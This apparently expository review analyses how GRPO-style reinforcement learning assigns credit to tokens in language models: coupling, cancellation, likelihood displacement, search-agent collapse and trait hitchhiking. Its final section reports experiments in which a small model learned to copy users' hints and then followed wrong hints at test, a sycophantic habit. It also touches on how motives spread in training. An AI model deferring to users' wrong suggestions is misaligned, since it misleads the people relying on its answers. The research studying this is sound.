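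The sign of the change flips only if the word occurs more often in one kind of completion than in the other. If it occurs in eight successes and ten failures, the change is $1-3\kappa$ for an occurrence in a success and $-1-\kappa$ for one in a failure. With $\kappa=0.5$ these are −0.5 and −1.5, so the word falls in both. This would explain why successes and failures have such similar shares of boosted tokens, because the rest of the batch affects a word similarly in both kinds of completion.

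The imbalance may exist because the word lowers the chance of success, or it may be luck. Luck alone can cause many tokens to flip. Suppose that a token is coupled at a strength of 5% to 10,000 other occurrences, whose advantages are +1 or −1 at random. Their combined push has a standard deviation of $0.05\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=5$, against 1 for the token's own push. About 42% of the tokens in successes would then fall and 42% of those in failures would rise, even though the rewards contain no information. Token flipping alone is therefore not evidence of hidden credit. Measuring it under random rewards would show how much of it is due to noise.

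Cheng and colleagues also argue that cancellation reduces variance. They expect the total scores of any two completions to the same prompt to overlap by some positive amount $c$, because the completions share many words. Since the advantages in a group sum to zero, the cross terms in the squared length of the update then add up to $-c\sum_i A_i^2$, which makes the update shorter.

Two independent completions to one prompt have an average overlap of exactly zero, because the mean score over all completions that the policy might write is zero. The assumption of a positive overlap therefore fails on average. For example, suppose the policy opens with "Okay" 90% of the time and "So" 10%. Two completions both open with "Okay" in 81% of pairs and overlap by +0.02. They open differently in 18% and overlap by −0.18, and both open with "So" in 1% and overlap by +1.62. Most pairs overlap positively,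 as Cheng and colleagues expect, but the average weighted by these frequencies is zero. The group's baseline still reduces variance, because it makes the squared weights smaller on all but the hardest prompts.

Measured gradients fit this account better than the assumption of a common overlap. In *BPPO*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of 16 completions per prompt for a small Qwen model on school mathematics, keeping only the largest entries. Two correct completions had much more similar gradients than completions to different prompts, and so did two incorrect ones, while correct and incorrect completions had low, negative similarity. Plain scores should behave this way because, if their average over all completions is zero, the averages for correct and incorrect completions must point in opposite directions. Multiplying by advantages of opposite sign then makes the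 two averages point in the same direction, so this part of the update does not cancel.

*Harder Is Better* (2026) assumes such alignment and very little cancellation between the weighted gradients from one question. This is reasonable for the part that separates successes from failures, but not for the far larger number of choices that don't separate them. If Zhao and colleagues' gradients already included the sign of the advantage, however, the negative similarity would mean that the underlying scores overlap, which would be evidence for cancellation.

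### Training on successes only

To see what failures contribute, Cheng and colleagues made two separate updates from the same saved model and the same batch. One used ordinary GRPO, and the other set the weights of all failures to zero. They measured the changes on the whole batch and used software to sort the tokens by part of speech. With successes only, most of the total boost went to template tokens such as symbols and articles. With full GRPO, the boost shifted towards nouns, verbs and conjunctions.

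Cheng and colleagues see this as credit moving from formatting to reasoning. The labels are a crude guide to such a shift, since "because" counts as reasoning whether or not it helps solve the problem. More seriously, training on successful samples raises the probability of the tokens in them by construction.

Suppose a group has four correct completions, and "Okay" and "So" are equally likely openings that don't affect correctness. If three of the correct completions open with "Okay" and one with "So", an update on the correct completions alone makes "Okay" more likely, so three of the four sampled openings rise in probability. If the next group has three "So" openings and one "Okay", three of the four rise again. Neither word becomes more likely on average, but measuring only the sampled tokens shows most of them rising in every update. In full GRPO, the change in the first group would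 have cancelled if its failures had also opened with "Okay" and "So" in a three-to-one ratio.

The same holds for any plain gradient step. Multiplying each token's change by its weight and adding up gives

$$\sum_j A_j\,\Delta\log\pi_j\approx\frac{\eta}{N}\Big\lVert\sum_k A_k g_k\Big\rVert^2\ge 0 .$$

When only successes have weight, this sum is their weighted total change, so their tokens must rise overall. In full GRPO, the tokens of successes must rise more, or fall less, overall than those of failures, though the difference can be too small to see in the shares of boosted and suppressed tokens.

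On average over fresh samples, the two kinds of training favour the same tokens. The expected push on a token in GRPO is $(\bar w_1-\bar w_0)\,\pi(Q-V)$, where $\bar w_1$ and $\bar w_0$ are the average advantages of correct and incorrect completions. Setting the weights of failures to zero replaces $\bar w_0$ by zero and changes nothing else. For large groups, the ratio of the new push to the old one is

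$$\frac{\bar w_1}{\bar w_1-\bar w_0}=1-p,$$

where $p$ is the success rate on the prompt. Training on successes alone therefore gives half of GRPO's expected push on a prompt that the policy solves half the time, and a tenth on one that it solves nine times in ten. An irrelevant template token gets zero either way. The shift from template to reasoning words in a single batch must then come mainly from noise that the failures offset, plus a different weighting of easy and hard prompts.

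Longer training runs support the same conclusion. In *Token Hidden Reward* (2025), training only on samples with positive advantages lowered average performance by 1.3% compared with GRPO. The loss should have been far greater if successes alone systematically taught the policy formatting instead of mathematics. But failures do more than offset noise. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that gradients from completions with negative advantages align considerably better with the final direction of the update than gradients from completions with positive advantages.

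### Whether the boosted tokens are the useful ones

Cheng and colleagues' best evidence doesn't depend on the luck of the batch. They sampled equal numbers of boosted and suppressed tokens and estimated the value of each by letting the policy finish the text many times. For every token they wrote 256 continuations that started after the token and 256 that started just before it, where the policy was free to choose something else. The estimated value is

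$$\frac{\text{success rate after the token}-\text{success rate before it}}{1-\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the token's probability. The division is necessary because the policy would often have chosen the same token anyway, which dilutes the difference.

Boosted tokens had a higher average value than suppressed ones in both successful and failed completions. A sound step in a failed completion can therefore gain probability even though its advantage is negative. Value was estimated from new continuations, so a completion's chance success could not inflate the estimates for its own tokens.

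The gap is small, and Cheng and colleagues plot it in thousandths. The estimate for a single token is far too noisy to show it, so only averages over many tokens can reveal it. At a success rate of one half, the difference between two averages of 256 results has a standard deviation of 0.044, and for a token with probability 0.9 the division raises this to 0.44. The true differences are probably small too, since most single words in a long solution hardly change the outcome.

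The gap was largest among roughly the 40% of tokens where the policy was most uncertain, and shrank when Cheng and colleagues added tokens with lower entropy. The expected push, $\pi(Q-V)$, predicts a similar pattern. If the policy nearly always writes one token, the average $V$ is close to that token's $Q$, so its $Q-V$ is close to zero even if the alternatives are bad.

Larger samples also widened the gap, whether the batch grew from 16 to 96 or the number of completions per prompt grew from 1 to 8. When nearly all completions succeeded or nearly all failed, the gap shrank or even became negative. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to coupling, which needs successes and failures in the same update. But a larger sample would widen the gap whatever its cause, because the noise averages out while the expected update stays the same. The results therefore show that a single update contains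 some correct credit, but not that coupling produced it.

Cheng and colleagues also updated the model repeatedly on the same batch. The gap widened with every step, and they conclude that it is not a coincidence of one step. However, repeated updates reuse the same lucky and unlucky completions, so they magnify the batch's noise along with its signal, and separating the two requires new batches.

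How much of an update is noise depends on the size of the batch. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, derive an approximation for how closely an update points along the true gradient. For an unbiased method and a batch of $B$ completions, the expected cosine of the angle between the two is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}},$$

where the noise scale $\nu$ is the variance from one completion divided by the squared length of the true gradient. They measured it for GRPO on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. It rose from 144 in episodes of five actions to 4,032 in episodes of 200.

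Cheng and colleagues trained with 256 completions per update. At a noise scale of 4,032, an update of that size would have a cosine of 0.24 with the true gradient, and only about 6% of its squared length would lie along that gradient. They did not measure this for language models, but their training results are consistent with heavy noise. GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO they tested only with at least 1,024 completions per update in mathematics and at least 2,048 for agents working in a computer terminal.

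Some words change steadily over many updates, so noise can't explain all of the changes. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) tracked log-probabilities on a fixed set of texts that the model had written before training, so no token could rise merely because the latest batch contained it. A straight line fitted most tokens' changes well. "Wait" and "but" rose throughout training, while "earlier" and "alternatively" fell. A random walk can resemble a trend, and coupled tokens would share the same walk, so repeating the training with different random seeds would be a stronger test. These measurements also don't show whether "wait" rose because it helps.

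A direct test of the common claim would average the changes in tokens whose estimated value is close to zero, over many independent batches and at prefixes outside those batches. Cheng and colleagues compare boosted tokens with suppressed ones, which doesn't show how tokens with near-zero value change on average.

### Coupling can also carry credit to the wrong place

Coupling can have a nonzero average effect. Suppose "Check" raises the chance of success in long calculations and makes no difference in short ones. If the network represents the two similarly, an update that makes "Check" more likely in long calculations also makes it more likely in short ones, where it does not help. The short calculations contribute nothing on average to this rise, which is spurious reinforcement by bias.

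*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) gives the exact formula for expected updates. An answer's log-probability changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the reward and the coupling with that answer, averaged over all prompts. A prompt where the reward and the coupling are uncorrelated contributes nothing. This formula contains no sampling noise, unlike the one for a single batch.

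They tested it on a tiny transformer that multiplies one-digit numbers. There are 64 problems and 100 possible answers to each, so they could calculate the expected update exactly. For every problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. Between runs they changed how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, but kept the number of checker errors per problem fixed.

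At the start, wrong answers made up about 12.8% of the rewarded ones. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%. The checker rewarded the answer on that problem but rejected it on the other 63, and the effect of those rejections carried over through the shared parameters. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16.0% on average, although individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%. In a control with separate parameters for each problem, the number of problems that shared the answer made almost no difference.

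The experiment shows that coupling can systematically change an answer's probability on one prompt because of rewards on others, even with exact gradients. A behavior that is useful on most prompts may spread to prompts where it is useless, and one that is useful on only a single prompt may disappear. This is not spurious reinforcement as defined here, because the wrong answers did earn rewards.

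The size of this effect in a large language model is hard to infer from a network with about 100,000 parameters and two-digit answers. *GUPO* (2026) compared the total gradients of different prompts in GRPO training and found that 262 of 563 pairs, or 46.5%, pointed in opposing directions. Prompts helped each other only slightly more often than they interfered, so a strong general effect is unlikely, but there could still be a strong effect on particular words.

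### Batches that keep successes and failures together

If cancellation matters, separating successful completions from failed ones should hurt performance. Cheng and colleagues tested this by splitting each batch into mini-batches, which the optimiser processes one after another, so that successes and failures never shared an update. Performance dropped substantially.

To first order, consecutive small updates add up to the same total as one joint update, so the damage must come from changes between the updates. Training on the successes changes the probabilities of the tokens in the failures, along with their scores and probability ratios, and clipping may then remove some of the opposing updates. *TTPO* (2026) describes a related problem in a method that applies GRPO only to failed completions. Without successes to offset them, penalties also fall on sound steps, so the method updates only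 the half of the tokens identified as most likely to be at fault.

Ordinary training software also splits a prompt's completions across updates, though less drastically. Cheng and colleagues sampled 1,024 completions at a time, eight for each of 128 prompts, and used 256 in each of four updates. If the software assigns completions to updates at random, all eight from one prompt stay together only about once in 16,000 times. Suppose four of the eight are correct, and one update receives three correct completions and one incorrect. With GRPO's advantages of +1 and −1, an opening shared by all eight has a net weight of +2 in that update, which is offset only in a later one.

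Query-preserved mini-batching keeps all completions to a prompt in the same update. Reward-balanced batching collects completions until successes and failures each make up a minimum share, and discards the surplus. The minimum was one half for the two larger models and one quarter for the smallest. Because the selection depends only on rewards, it doesn't favour irrelevant tokens on average. Cheng and colleagues compared the two changes with standard GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

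| Model | Standard GRPO | Prompts kept together | Rewards balanced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

With both changes, accuracy rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain, 7.2 points, was for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose standard run collapsed during training. The changes kept that model stable, but the comparison can't show how much they would add to a run that was already stable.

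Cheng and colleagues report neither error bars nor the number of seeds for these scores. When Zhao and colleagues trained the same GRPO configuration three times, the standard deviation of accuracy on a single benchmark was 0.4 to 0.8 points. Given that variation, the 4.2-point gain for the smallest model is probably real, while the 1.7-point gain for Qwen3-4B-Base is less certain, especially as accuracy fell on two of the six benchmarks. Balancing rewards also requires the policy to generate extra completions that it never trains on, so part of the gain may come from using more compute to select data.

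All three models belong to the Qwen family, and every benchmark is mathematical. One of the models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21 points from coin-toss rewards in Shao and colleagues' experiments, so its scores can change a lot for reasons unrelated to credit. Llama or OLMo models, which did not gain from such rewards, would test the two batching methods better.

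## Studies in which failed samples pull down correct ones

The coupling that lets failures offset noise can also make correct completions less likely. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* reports that the likelihood of a correct completion (the probability the policy gives its whole text) often barely rises after a GRPO update and sometimes falls. The researchers call this lazy likelihood displacement. In their explanation, nearly correct failures contain many of the same tokens in similar contexts, GRPO penalises every token in a failure equally, and the penalties carry over to the correct completions.

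### One update per question

The researchers tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They sampled eight completions per question and kept the questions with both correct and incorrect completions. For each of these questions, they started from the original parameters, made one GRPO update on that question alone, and measured the average change in the log-likelihood of its correct completions.

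For a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained on AIME problems, correct completions became less likely on a significant share of the questions. For the two Qwen models, many correct completions barely changed in likelihood. Removing the penalties on failures made the log-likelihood gains much larger, several-fold for many of the worst-affected questions. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, however, some questions gained less without the penalties, so penalizing failures can also help.

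A theorem identifies the questions at risk. It uses the same last-layer approximation as Cheng and colleagues' coupling formula and ignores clipping. Let $c_k$ be the coupling of token $k$ to a given correct completion, summed over that completion's tokens, and let $p$ be the share of the group that is correct. Apart from a term that depends on the output layer's weights, the completion's likelihood rises less, or falls, as this quantity grows:

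$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{failures}}c_k\;-\;\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{successes}}c_k .$$

The square roots are GRPO's advantages. If seven of eight completions are correct, each token of the failed one has a weight of 2.65 and each token of a correct one has a weight of 0.38, so a single near miss on an easy question can greatly reduce the probability of correct completions.

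The researchers ranked about 50 questions per model by this quantity and compared the top 15 with the 15 whose correct completions gained least. The lists overlapped by 75% for both models, against 26% and 32% for random rankings. This is good evidence that similar failures cause the effect. But each question had only one group of eight completions, so the test doesn't show whether another group would have had the same effect.

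### Correct completions rise in the average update

The expected update on a single question can't make correct completions less likely on average. Let $p$ now be the policy's true success rate on the question, which is the sum of the probabilities of all correct completions. The average score of a correct completion is then $\nabla p/p$. The expected update moves the parameters along $\nabla p$, so for a small step

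$$\mathbb E\big[\Delta\log\pi(y)\mid y\text{ correct}\big]\approx\Big\langle\frac{\nabla p}{p},\,\eta\,\nabla p\Big\rangle=\frac{\eta}{p}\,\lVert\nabla p\rVert^2\ge 0 .$$

A correct completion can still become less likely if a more common correct approach displaces it, even though the success rate rises. In the 17 × 24 example, splitting eventually displaced rounding in this way.

Noise in the updates can systematically lower the likelihood of correct completions. Suppose a completion contains one of two equally likely, equally good words, and an update shifts the log-odds between them by 1 in a random direction. The word's probability moves from 50% to either 73% or 27%, so its log-probability rises by 0.38 or falls by 0.62, an average loss of 0.12. A long completion contains many such choices, and the losses add up. More generally, no update can raise the log-likelihood averaged over everything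 the old policy might write. With large, noisy steps, correct and failed completions can therefore both become less likely while the success rate stays the same.

This explanation works less well for the one-question experiment, because the researchers measured the same completions they had trained on. Training on a correct completion raises the probability of its own tokens, so a fall in that probability requires either that the completion is strongly coupled to the failures in its group or that the step is too large for the approximation to hold.

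### Reducing the penalty on similar tokens

The proposed remedy, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), scores each token of an incorrect completion by its total coupling to the group's correct completions. If the score exceeds a threshold, NTHR reduces the penalty on that token.

In one example, the task is to count the odd primes below 30. A failed completion lists the primes and the odd numbers but omits 29 from the final set and answers 8 instead of 9. Its high-scoring tokens include "prime", "odd" and "intersection", which belong to sound steps. The researchers found many such tokens, but they use examples rather than a count to show that the tokens match key reasoning steps.

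Removing the penalty from high-scoring tokens raised the likelihood of correct completions more than removing it from the same number of random tokens. This confirms that the scores predict the coupling. The researchers also tested whether the change improves the policy, using full training runs and five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Training problems | GRPO | With NTHR | Gain |
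|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | MATH | 11.72 | 12.66 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MATH | 26.96 | 28.48 | 1.52 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 41.14 | 41.94 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepScaler | 37.80 | 39.60 | 1.80 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH | 33.88 | 36.30 | 2.42 |

The gains are all in the same direction, but they depend on few questions. The 3-billion-parameter model improved by 12.5 points on AMC, or five of 40 questions, and its changes on the other four benchmarks nearly cancel out.

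*Token Hidden Reward*, a follow-up by mostly the same group, extends the score to tokens in correct completions. A token's hidden reward is positive if GRPO's update on that token makes the correct completions more likely, and negative if it makes them less likely. Most tokens score close to zero. Training only on the tokens with high-magnitude scores performed about as well as full GRPO. About 90% of these tokens were also among those where the policy was most uncertain.

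The researchers then increased the advantages of tokens with positive hidden reward by 10% and reduced those of tokens with negative hidden reward by 10%, or did the reverse. The table shows accuracy on six benchmarks under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. For the three hardest benchmarks, the other columns show the success rate of one sampled attempt and the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. All figures are percentages.

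| Model and training | Greedy | One sampled attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-1.5B, GRPO | 34.8 | 21.3 | 72.5 |
| Math-1.5B, high-magnitude tokens only | 34.8 | 20.3 | 72.5 |
| Math-1.5B, positive tokens favoured | 36.3 | 18.1 | 73.6 |
| Math-1.5B, negative tokens favoured | 36.4 | 21.9 | 76.7 |
| Math-7B, GRPO | 42.7 | 28.6 | 79.2 |
| Math-7B, high-magnitude tokens only | 43.3 | 27.8 | 76.7 |
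| Math-7B, positive tokens favoured | 46.8 | 26.6 | 76.9 |
| Math-7B, negative tokens favoured | 44.0 | 29.7 | 80.0 |

Favouring negative tokens holds back the correct completions in the sample, which leaves more probability for alternatives. *Token Hidden Reward* treats this as exploration. On both models, favouring negative tokens solved more problems in 256 attempts than GRPO and also improved the success rate of a single sampled attempt, while favouring positive tokens lowered that rate. A small rise in the likelihood of sampled correct completions is therefore not harmful in itself, since the policy may be moving probability to correct completions that were not sampled.

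### Tokens with conflicting updates

In *GTPO*, Simoni, Fontana and colleagues (2025) try to protect tokens that every good answer needs, such as the tags that separate reasoning from the final answer. They call a token conflicting if it appears at the same position, counted from the start or the end, in at least one success and one failure. Their method removes the penalty on opening and closing runs of conflicting tokens in failures and doubles the reinforcement of these runs in successes.

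They point out that GRPO's division by length can penalise a useful shared opening when correct samples are longer than incorrect ones. But a different opening would receive the same penalty unless it changed the samples' lengths or the chance of success. Removing the division would fix the problem without treating shared tokens differently.

GTPO's weighting also introduces a bias. Suppose a group has four successes and four failures, and the policy opens with "Okay" 90% of the time and "So" 10% of the time, neither of which affects success. Under GRPO without division by length, the logit of "Okay" stays the same on average. Under GTPO it rises by about 0.06 per group, because GTPO removes the penalties on a word that appears in both successful and failed completions, which "Okay" almost always does and "So" often doesn't. GRPO would produce the same rise for a word that increased the chance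 of success by 33 percentage points. This bias may be useful for a required tag, but it reinforces "Okay" even though the word has no effect on success.

Simoni and colleagues also propose that GRPO collapses because failed samples sharply penalise tokens to which the policy gave high probability. Their general formula for the gradient contradicts this, because the gradient on a token's own logit has a factor of $1-\pi$, which is close to zero for such tokens.

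In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on school mathematics, the treatment of conflicting tokens, used alone, beat GRPO for about 2,500 steps and then fell below it. The full method, which also discards high-entropy completions and penalises entropy in the rest, stayed ahead. The early lead suggests that protecting shared tokens can help for a time, but the final results depend on the entropy controls.

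### The collapse of search agents

The damage is most severe in models that learn to answer questions with a search engine. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models with GRPO. The likelihood of correct completions stayed flat at first, then declined slowly from about step 60, and rewards rose during both phases. After step 120 the likelihood dropped sharply, gradients exploded and training collapsed.

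They attribute this to a "death spiral" in which the policy becomes less confident as correct completions become less likely. Low-confidence tokens have larger gradients, so penalties on failures then lower the likelihood of correct completions even further. When they repeated the one-update test on a 3-billion-parameter model, correct completions became less likely on more than half of the questions between steps 120 and 140.

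Failures in this task often resemble successes. In one pair of completions, the model searched for the winner of the 2015 grand final of the NRL, an Australian rugby league, and retrieved nearly the same documents both times. The answer "North Queensland Cowboys" earned the reward, but "North Queensland" did not. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of failures retrieved the same documents as a successful completion.

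This overlap alone should shrink the gain for a good step, such as a good search, but should not make the step less likely. Suppose half of all completions succeed, and every success begins with a good search, as do 60% of failures. Then 80% of completions begin with a good search, and 62.5% of those succeed, so the expected push on good searches is $0.8\times(0.625-0.5)=+0.1$. If every failure also began with a good search, the push would be zero.

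Noise is a plausible cause of the loss. Deng and colleagues sampled only five completions per prompt in their main runs, and credit assigned to a whole completion gets noisier as the completion includes more decisions. *Critical-State RL* (2026) proves this for a model of an agent that makes $K$ decisions, each with its own reward. Giving every decision the total reward instead of its own leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but the number of samples needed for the same accuracy grows in proportion to $K$.

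Two other explanations are a mismatch between the sampling and training programs and excessive weights on very unlikely failures. Deng and colleagues reject both because neither explains why PPO is more stable on such tasks. Noise would explain the difference, since PPO's value network reduces the variance of each token's advantage.

Their remedy adds a penalty when an update lowers the total likelihood of an action, such as a search query, in a completion with a non-negative advantage. Only the tokens that became less likely count towards the penalty. Ordinary GRPO collapsed within 300 steps on all four Qwen models tested, and the penalty prevented this. Average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 33.6% to 44.1% for the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model and from 35.0% to 48.0% for the 7-billion-parameter base model. The GRPO scores in this comparison came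 from the best checkpoints before collapse. The falling likelihoods are clearly part of the collapse, but these results don't show what caused them, because the penalty would stabilise training whether they came from noise, clipping or a mismatch between programs.

### Noise, shared parameters or bias

Cheng and colleagues regard the cancellation between successes and failures as a useful filter, while researchers studying displacement consider some of it harmful. Both use nearly the same coupling formula, so they disagree about how the update that remains after cancellation affects good steps. Cheng and colleagues' estimates of token value suggest that the filter helps on average, but it could still cause large losses in particular groups of samples.

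Several results suggest that these losses come from finite samples. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) notes that opposing updates to a shared prefix nearly cancel and that the small remainder changes sign at random from step to step. *ANCORA* (2026) attributes displacement to penalties that fall on the few failures in the sample instead of spreading over all possible failures. However, it wrongly describes the original experiments as using only groups of failures.

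Evidence from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, looks more systematic. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that 99.63% of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass over the data kept losing it in the next three. But DPO reused the same pairs in every pass, so any accidental similarity between two answers had the same effect each time. GRPO draws new completions, so the effects of accidental similarities may cancel out.

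Shared parameters could still cause a lasting loss. Even in the expected update, they can carry a penalty on a step from a context where it hurts to a similar one where it helps. Larger networks may separate such contexts better. The gains from NTHR don't shrink with model size, which is evidence against a simple shortage of parameters. That evidence is weak, because the models are all small and the gains depend on few questions.

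An experiment could settle whether these decreases come from noise, a biased algorithm or shared parameters. It would draw many independent groups for the same question and make one update for each from the same starting parameters. It would then average the changes in the success rate and in the probability of steps known to be useful, measured at prefixes outside the training groups. If the average decrease shrinks towards zero as the number of groups grows, the decreases in individual groups are noise. If it persists, repeating the test with plain gradient steps, without clipping or division by length, would show whether the algorithm is biased. A decrease that remains only when the model trains on several questions together would come from shared parameters.

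## Experiments on traits that the reward does not mention

Developers usually care less about single tokens than about traits of whole completions, such as a friendly style, a habit of agreeing with the user, or a motive that a model states in its reasoning. A useless trait can become more common if it tends to appear in successful completions, even though training does not, on average, change the probability of a useless token at a given prefix. Biologists have studied the same problem in animals, where breeding for one trait often changes others.

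### The Price equation

In 1970, George Price published a general formula for how the average of a trait changes in a population. The average can change because animals with more of the trait leave more offspring than others, or because offspring differ from their parents. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same formula for language models, with completions in place of animals.

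Let $m(y)$ measure how strongly completion $y$ shows the trait, and let $\bar m$ be its average over everything the policy might write. An update multiplies the probability of $y$ by a factor $\omega(y)$, which corresponds to reproductive success. The new probabilities must still sum to one, so $\omega$ averages 1 under the old policy. The change in the trait is then

$$\Delta\bar m=\underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,m)}_{\text{selection}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E[\omega\,\Delta m]}_{\text{transmission}} .$$

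Suppose half of all completions are friendly. If an update makes each friendly completion 10% more likely and every other completion 10% less likely, the covariance is 0.05 and the friendly share rises from 50% to 55%.

The transmission term covers changes in the trait score of a fixed completion. It is zero for any trait that a reader can judge from the text, because a friendly answer stays friendly whichever version of the model wrote it. It can be nonzero for internal traits, such as the activity of part of the network, because the same text may produce different activity after the update.

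The equation holds for any change in a policy, whatever caused it. When the transmission term is zero, the covariance is the new average minus the old one, computed over the old policy's samples. A close fit between the equation and a training run therefore shows that the researchers measured $\omega$ accurately, but not why the trait changed. Explaining the change requires a link between $\omega$ and the rewards.

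### When the selection term is zero

Under the simplest link, each completion would gain probability in proportion to its average advantage $A(y)$, so that $\omega=1+\eta A(y)$. The selection term would then be $\eta\operatorname{Cov}(A,m)$, and a trait that does not covary with advantage would not change.

A gradient step on a neural network is more complicated because whole completions affect each other through coupling, just as single tokens do. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* derives this result. Splitting the covariance among the individual token choices helps show what this does to a trait.

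$Q$ and $V$ are the chances of success just after and just before the policy picks a token. Define $Q^m$ and $V^m$ in the same way as the expected trait score after and before the choice. Then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(r,m)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t (Q_t-V_t)\,(Q^m_t-V^m_t)\Big],$$

where $r$ is the reward and the sum runs over the positions in the completion. Products from different positions drop out because, at every prefix, the expected change in either forecast is zero. A choice therefore contributes only if it affects both the chance of success and the trait.

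In the earlier example with "So" and "Thus", the covariance between success and containing "So" is 0.12, all of it from the choice of method rather than the choice of word. If every prefix had its own logits, one RLOO update would on average raise the share of completions with "So" by 0.06 times the learning rate. The factor of 0.06 is smaller than the covariance because the gradient weights each choice by its probability.

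Because of this weighting, zero covariance does not quite guarantee zero change. If one choice links the trait to success and another links it to failure, their contributions can cancel in the covariance but not in the update. The guarantee is exact only if no choice affects both the trait and success, and the network keeps different prefixes separate.

The formula also explains how two descriptions of selection differ. *Physics of RL*, a post that models how motives spread in training, starts from the hypothesis that patterns of thought that correlate with high reward become more common. In the behavioral selection model from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, a pattern gains to the extent that it leads to behavior that causes its selection. At a fixed prefix, this causal description is right. The policy draws each token at random there, as in a randomized experiment, so any difference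 in success after a token is an effect of that token. Across the policy's output as a whole, correlation with reward can be enough for a pattern to become more common.

### A simulated trait with no effect on reward

Soubki and colleagues first tested a policy small enough for exact calculation. It had 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, all equally likely at the start. Every action had a hidden quality that set its chance of earning a reward, and either had the trait or lacked it. The reward did not depend on the trait, but the researchers controlled how strongly the trait correlated with quality. They trained the policy with 2,000 GRPO updates, using groups of eight and no clipping.

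Averaged over five random seeds, the trait became more common when it correlated positively with quality and less common when it correlated negatively. The Price equation matched the curves exactly because it is an identity. When the selection term was estimated from at least 64 samples per update, the estimated total change over the run was within about half a percentage point of the true change. Smaller samples gave errors of up to 2.4 points.

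The simulation shows that a trait can become more common even though it doesn't help, but the simulation's design makes this unavoidable. Each action has a fixed quality and a fixed trait, so the policy can't keep an action's quality and drop its trait. A language model that solves a problem first and chooses its closing words later can change those words and keep the solution.

### Following a user's hint

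The same researchers then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on arithmetic questions with four answer options. Except in a control group, each prompt contained a suggestion, such as "My guess is B", which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Each run made 100 updates, each on 16 new questions with eight completions per question. The runs didn't use clipping or division by length, so neither can have biased the result.

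To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked the model each of 512 questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time. The score is how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the hint pointed to it. It is 0 for a model that ignores hints and 1 for a model that always copies them.

Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test. Models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, ended up following almost none. The Price estimates, averaged over three seeds, differed from the measured changes by less than 0.033.

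Following hints helped the model earn the reward in training, so this was not spurious reinforcement. Soubki and colleagues call it hitchhiking because the reward has no term for hints. Completions were limited to 16 tokens, which left little room for working, and a blind guess succeeds 25% of the time. Copying a hint that is right half the time doubles that rate. The model learned this useful shortcut and then applied it to a test in which every hint was wrong, which is a serious failure of generalization.

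Their two examples from biology differ in the same way. When the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, the animals also developed floppy ears and spotted coats, which played no part in the selection. The other example, the long tail of the male widowbird, is more like hint-following. Soubki and colleagues describe the tail as a mere correlate of fitness, but in the experiment they cite, a researcher glued extra feathers to some males' tails, and those males had more success in mating.

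The runs with 25% hint accuracy are the most informative about the common claim. In these runs, copying a hint is exactly as good as guessing blindly, so the theory predicts that training will not reinforce copying. The habit did not take hold, even though a quarter of the copied answers earned a reward and every token in those answers had a positive weight in any group with mixed results. The evidence is limited to three runs of a very small model. If the model also got better at arithmetic, copying would have become worse than the model's average, and training would have discouraged the habit rather than having no effect on it.

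### Features inside the network

A third experiment followed traits inside Qwen3.5-2B-Base as it trained on school mathematics. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features, and scored each completion by a feature's highest activation on any token. They chose five features that correlated positively with correct answers before training, five that correlated negatively, and five controls with a correlation close to zero. They trained only the layers above the one they measured, to keep the transmission term at zero.

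Over 20 updates, the positive features generally rose and the negative ones fell. Most of this change happened within the first three to five updates, while accuracy kept improving after that. For these ten features, the estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. The controls stayed close to their starting levels overall.

More precise measurements from a second set of runs, which trained every layer, show that the controls did move. In the first of these runs, selection lowered all five controls by 0.01 to 0.14 between the start and the third update, while the other ten features changed by 0.10 to 0.83. In the second run, all five estimates were again negative, and four were clearly different from zero. Sampling noise in the updates is unlikely to lower the same features in separate runs.

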